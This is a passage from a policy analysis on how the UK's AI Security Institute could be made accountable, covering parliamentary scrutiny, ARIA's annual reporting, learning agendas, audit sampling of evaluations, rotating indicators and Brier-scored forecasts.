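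Departments can commission their own evaluations. DSIT (2025) expected to spend roughly 1% to 10% of a programme's budget on evaluating it. At AISI's £66 million a year, that would be £660,000 to £6.6 million, though the guideline was for programmes and may not apply to a whole institute. DSIT also planned to require programmes with budgets over £40 million to have a steering group that provides outside challenge. The Alignment Project, at £27 million in February 2026, would have been too small to need one.

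DSIT acknowledged that the effects of research are slow to appear and hard to trace, and more spending on evaluation would not change that. It is unclear whether any of the strategy still applies to AISI after its move to the Cabinet Office.

### Scrutiny by legislators

Legislators can ask why an institute chose one kind of work over another, a question auditors usually leave to ministers, but they first have to get the institute to meet them. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to AISI director Henry de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that AISI had not confirmed a meeting almost two months after the committee requested one. AISI then proposed a date during a parliamentary recess, when members would be away. The delay fell in the summer when the government moved AISI to a new department, which may explain it, but Byrne wrote that public institutions should not treat Parliament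 this way.

AISI gave evidence in public on 13 October, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first, followed by representatives of four AI companies, then AISI and senior officials. Hearing all the witnesses on the same day let MPs put the former employees' warnings to the companies and ask the companies and AISI how they worked together.

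The reorganisation has left a gap in oversight of AISI. The committee's formal job is to examine the business department and its public bodies, but AISI now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which a different committee normally scrutinises. Each committee could assume that the other is watching AISI's budget. They could prevent this by agreeing which of them will question AISI's directors every year.

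Public hearings are also a poor way to learn about secret tests. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members can see classified material, oversees MI5, MI6 and GCHQ. The committee could read AISI's unpublished findings on biological weapons, for instance, and tell Parliament whether the institute was doing serious work. The prime minister would probably have to agree to widen the committee's remit first. The congressional intelligence committees could do something similar for CAISI's national security work.

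A committee that could read an institute's unpublished files would learn more than any published indicator could reveal, but the public would have to trust its conclusions without seeing the evidence. Members would also depend on the institute to tell them which files exist. They would be harder to mislead if they had a full list of the year's tests and could choose which files to read.

### What the November 2026 report would mean for AISI

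The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026) praises AISI's "invaluable work" but identifies ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. Britain has no statutory power to obtain models for testing, and the committee stresses that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release. Britain also lacks independent verification of developers' safety claims and compulsory incident reporting. The committee also wants powers to restrict or halt a model's use.

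In 2024 Computer Weekly reported that MPs on the science committee were concerned that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. The government later said it would give AISI a basis in statute, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. By November 2026 Britain still had no legislation on the safety of the most advanced AI.

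If AISI had a legal right to access models, the number of tests it ran would depend more on its own effort, so that number would be a fairer basis for judging the institute. That would also make it more tempting to turn the number into a target.

The right would have limits because, as the committee acknowledges, most leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, outside Britain's jurisdiction. In September, American companies reportedly withheld models from AISI at the White House's request. If a British law had forced them to choose between the two governments, they might well have chosen their own.

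Independent verification would probably bring AISI more work, whether it did the checking itself or supervised others. The prime minister has since endorsed the idea. In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham proposed that independent experts check how well developers manage risks, and suggested that they might work inside the companies. Experts based inside a company would see things that visiting testers could not, but they would also form friendships with its staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long each of its inspectors can be stationed at a power plant, to protect their objectivity.

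AISI's findings would also matter more to companies if a bad result could delay a release. Developers would have more reason to lobby the institute and challenge its methods, and a mistake would do them more harm. AISI would therefore need better records and a way for developers to dispute its results. The committee wants the government to decide how much risk is acceptable and to answer to Parliament for those decisions. This would give testers some protection, because a minister would have to make and defend the unpopular decisions.

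The last of the ten gaps the committee listed is insufficient protection for whistle-blowers. If ministers extended any new protection to AISI's own staff, it could help expose gaming at very little cost. The 2006 audit of English ambulance services and the Phoenix investigation both began with whistle-blowers.

### How ARIA reports on high-risk research

AISI could also become more independent of ministers. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* discusses turning it into an arm's-length body, a public organisation that runs its own affairs at some distance from a government department. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research, is one such body. Its founding law requires it to present an annual report to Parliament, whereas one of DSIT's annual reports covered AISI's work in a few sentences.

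ARIA's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025–26* (2026) shows that a body can take long-term risks and still report on its performance. The agency had 86 staff and spent £152.3 million, but it did not try to spend its full limit of £183.9 million. It adjusts funding as evidence arrives, which can mean stopping a programme, and it would have much less reason to do so if it were under pressure to spend its whole budget before the financial year ended in March.

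ARIA introduced annual evaluations of its programmes and reported changing direction on some of its work, including parts of its Safeguarded AI programme. Its chair wrote that programme directors need the freedom to stop projects and move money when something fails. An AISI alignment team that had ruled out several approaches could explain what it had learned in a similar report.

ARIA does have some targets. One was to launch calls for proposals for seven new programmes that had met its diversity measures during their development. It launched eight and reported exceeding the target, but only six of them met the measure for gender and only three the measure for geography, so at most three met the full condition. ARIA put the number of launches first, but it disclosed the shortfalls in the same paragraph, describing them as marginal, so readers can check its claim.

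It is too early to tell whether the model works. ARIA wants to be judged by the "lives, industries, and communities transformed" by its research, but it is three years old and has set no date for that judgement. For now, Parliament has to rely mainly on ARIA's own view of which programmes are promising. ARIA could game this arrangement by describing every failure as a useful lesson. Expert reviewers could check for this by judging whether a failed project had taught anything useful.

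ARIA's independence has also raised questions about conflicts of interest. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had accepted a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep the chairmanship. In a letter to Narayan of 4 September 2026, published by the House of Commons, Chi Onwurah called this "a clear conflict of interest", because much of the research that ARIA funds involves AI.

Onwurah asked what assessment the government had made before agreeing to this, and how it would stop commercially valuable information from reaching Anthropic. She also asked whether some conflicts are too serious to manage through recusal, or leaving the room for relevant decisions. Recusal works well for a single grant to a company that a board member partly owns, but less well for a chair who helps set the agency's attitude to risk, which affects nearly everything it funds.

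The letter does not allege that anyone misused information. But ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with AISI in July 2025, and AISI tests Anthropic's models. If AISI got its own board, the government would need to decide in advance which outside jobs its members could hold. ARIA's advisers include DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its board includes a senior executive from another Alphabet company. These choices are reasonable for an agency trying to bring inventions to market, but they would be much harder to defend at a body that tests Alphabet's models.

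### Learning agendas

The US Evidence Act of 2018 offers another way to plan over several years, by requiring large federal departments to publish a learning agenda with their four-year strategic plans. The agenda lists questions the department wants to answer, the data and methods it might use, and the obstacles it expects. The department must also publish a yearly evaluation plan.

CAISI could use its learning agenda to ask how many serious flaws a 20-day test misses that a 50-day test would catch, or how often developers' repairs still work a year later. Staff would make progress by answering these questions, even if the answers were embarrassing. The agenda would also give a long project an official place in the department's plans, which might make it harder to cancel in a busy month.

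This adds fairly little work, since the department only has to write the plan and do research it should want anyway. The main weakness is that leaving a question unanswered has few consequences. Managers can also choose questions with comfortable answers or word them so broadly that any study would count as progress. Publishing a short yearly note on each question, including those staff had dropped, would make these problems easier to spot.

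The Commerce Department has to follow the Act, but it can decide whether its learning agenda includes a question about CAISI. There is little evidence that learning agendas improve decisions. Departments have had them only since the early 2020s, and no study appears to have tested whether programmes with a learning agenda do better than similar programmes without one.

### Indicators that are harder to game

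An institute could publish several indicators without setting a required level for any of them. For AISI, these might include tests by depth, models requested and refused, and days between a warning and a repair. Publication would cost little and would let MPs notice changes, but one of the indicators could become an informal target. Britain has tried a mild version of this with DSIT's recent indicators, but they had so little to do with AISI that they provide almost no evidence of how the institute would respond.

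Unannounced sampling would check the quality of the evaluations an institute counts. After the year ended, an outside reviewer would pick some finished evaluations at random and read the complete files. Staff wouldn't know which evaluations the reviewer would choose, so they would have a reason to do all of them properly.

Checking a small random sample of tests can be quite effective. Suppose an institute reports 30 tests, and six were much shallower than it claimed. A reviewer who picked five at random would have about a 70% chance of finding at least one of the six. If only two were shallow, the chance would be 31%. Reading the files for five tests might take a few weeks, which is little work compared with running 30 tests. The institute could still mislead the reviewer by writing impressive files, so the reviewer should also talk to the testers and perhaps repeat part of a test.

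Sampling patients' records exposed the false waiting times in Phoenix, but inspection did not stop the gaming at Wiltshire's ambulance service. No AI safety institute is known to have randomly sampled its finished evaluations.

Rotating the measures would make it harder for staff to prepare for a particular number. An outside body could keep a list of ten indicators and reveal only at the end of the year which three it would examine closely. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a comparable NIST programme, which tests AI models on datasets that developers cannot use for training. The comparison is limited because AI developers and civil servants respond to hidden tests in different ways.

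Rotating the indicators makes it harder to compare one year with the next. British auditors found that departments' data improved when measures stayed the same, so the institute should record all ten indicators every year even if the outside body examines only three. There seems to be no evidence from a research agency on whether rotation reduces gaming.

AISI could also report separately on testing and research. In its annual report, it might give the money and staff time spent on each, and judge testing by its speed and depth and research by expert review. If the share spent on research fell from 40% to 25% in a year, an MP would see the drop even if the total number of achievements rose. ARIA already publishes a simple breakdown of its spending, including £128.5 million on research and development and £10.4 million on staff.

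Separate reporting would take little effort, but managers could relabel work. They might still list a researcher under research after she spent half the year helping with urgent tests. Checking a sample of time sheets would catch some of this. The economic case for separating measurable work from the rest is good, but nobody appears to have tested this kind of reporting at an AI safety institute.

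### Scoring an institute's forecasts

AISI's founding paper gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Under one proposal that fits this mission, AISI would record predictions about AI and publish how accurate they were. Neither the institute nor ministers appear to have suggested this, and no AI safety institute is known to have tried it.

AISI's existing warnings would be difficult to score. In the letter that Burnham read to MPs, its directors wrote that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", and added that they were highly uncertain. This was a reasonable way to warn a prime minister, but the passage has no probability or date, so nobody could show that it was wrong.

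A forecast that can be scored needs a precise question, a deadline and a probability. The usual measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the formula is:

score = (probability − result)²

The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)², or 0.09, if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and the final score is the average over all the questions.

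| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score if the forecast is well judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| 99% | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 |

The last column assumes that events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time, and likewise for the other rows. The Brier score rewards honesty because forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. If the true chance is 70%, exaggerating the forecast from 70% to 90% worsens the average score from 0.21 to 0.25.

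Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, would have made a good forecasting question. After GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, an outsider could have asked AISI how likely another model was to succeed by the end of 2026. AISI gave no such forecast, but de Zoete's surprise at the result suggests that AISI would have given a low probability. A forecast of 20% would have scored 0.64, and one of 60% would have scored 0.16.

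The questions could also be about harm outside the laboratory. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. A good forecast in September of that rise would have helped hospitals and companies, and anyone could have checked it against the centre's figures.

An institute could game the score most easily by choosing easy questions. Suppose it answers ten hard questions with well-judged 70% forecasts, for an expected average score of 0.21. It then adds ten trivial questions, such as whether any developer will release a model this month, and answers each with 99% confidence. Its expected average score falls to 0.11, although it has learned nothing more about AI.

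Most of this temptation would go away if outsiders set the questions. They could be a small group, such as someone from the National Cyber Security Centre, an adviser to a parliamentary committee and an independent researcher. AISI could suggest topics, since its staff know what is coming, but the group would choose the wording and the deadline. The group should also fix the conditions of any test in advance, because AISI could otherwise change the result by giving a model more computing power.

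The group could give the same questions to independent forecasters and to a simple formula that assumes past trends will continue, then compare AISI's score with theirs. A score of 0.20 would be impressive if the others got 0.30 and disappointing if they got 0.12.

A single year's score would still depend heavily on luck. In nearly one year out of four, an institute that gave well-judged 70% forecasts on 20 unrelated questions would score no better than someone who answered 50% to everything. Ministers would need several years of forecasts before drawing firm conclusions. AI questions are also often related, so one unexpected breakthrough could spoil many forecasts at once. The role of luck is a good reason not to tie funding or jobs to the score.

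A successful warning can also hurt AISI's score. Suppose AISI forecasts an 80% chance that criminals will break a new model's safeguards within a month of its release, and the developer responds by fixing them. The criminals fail, and AISI gets a poor score of 0.64 even though its warning worked. To reduce this problem, AISI could forecast what would happen if the developer released the model unchanged, and the group would cancel the question if the developer changed it. AISI could give secret forecasts to an auditor on the day it made them, and the auditor could publish the combined score later.

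Weather services have long scored their forecasts, and an American intelligence research agency used Brier scores in a series of forecasting tournaments that began in 2011. The tournaments showed that some people predict political events much better than others and that training helps. They did not test whether scoring makes a public body more accountable. Even 20 questions a year would take AISI staff time, perhaps a few days per question if the researchers discussed each one properly. Much of that discussion would be useful anyway, because testers and researchers would have to say what they expected before the next model arrived.
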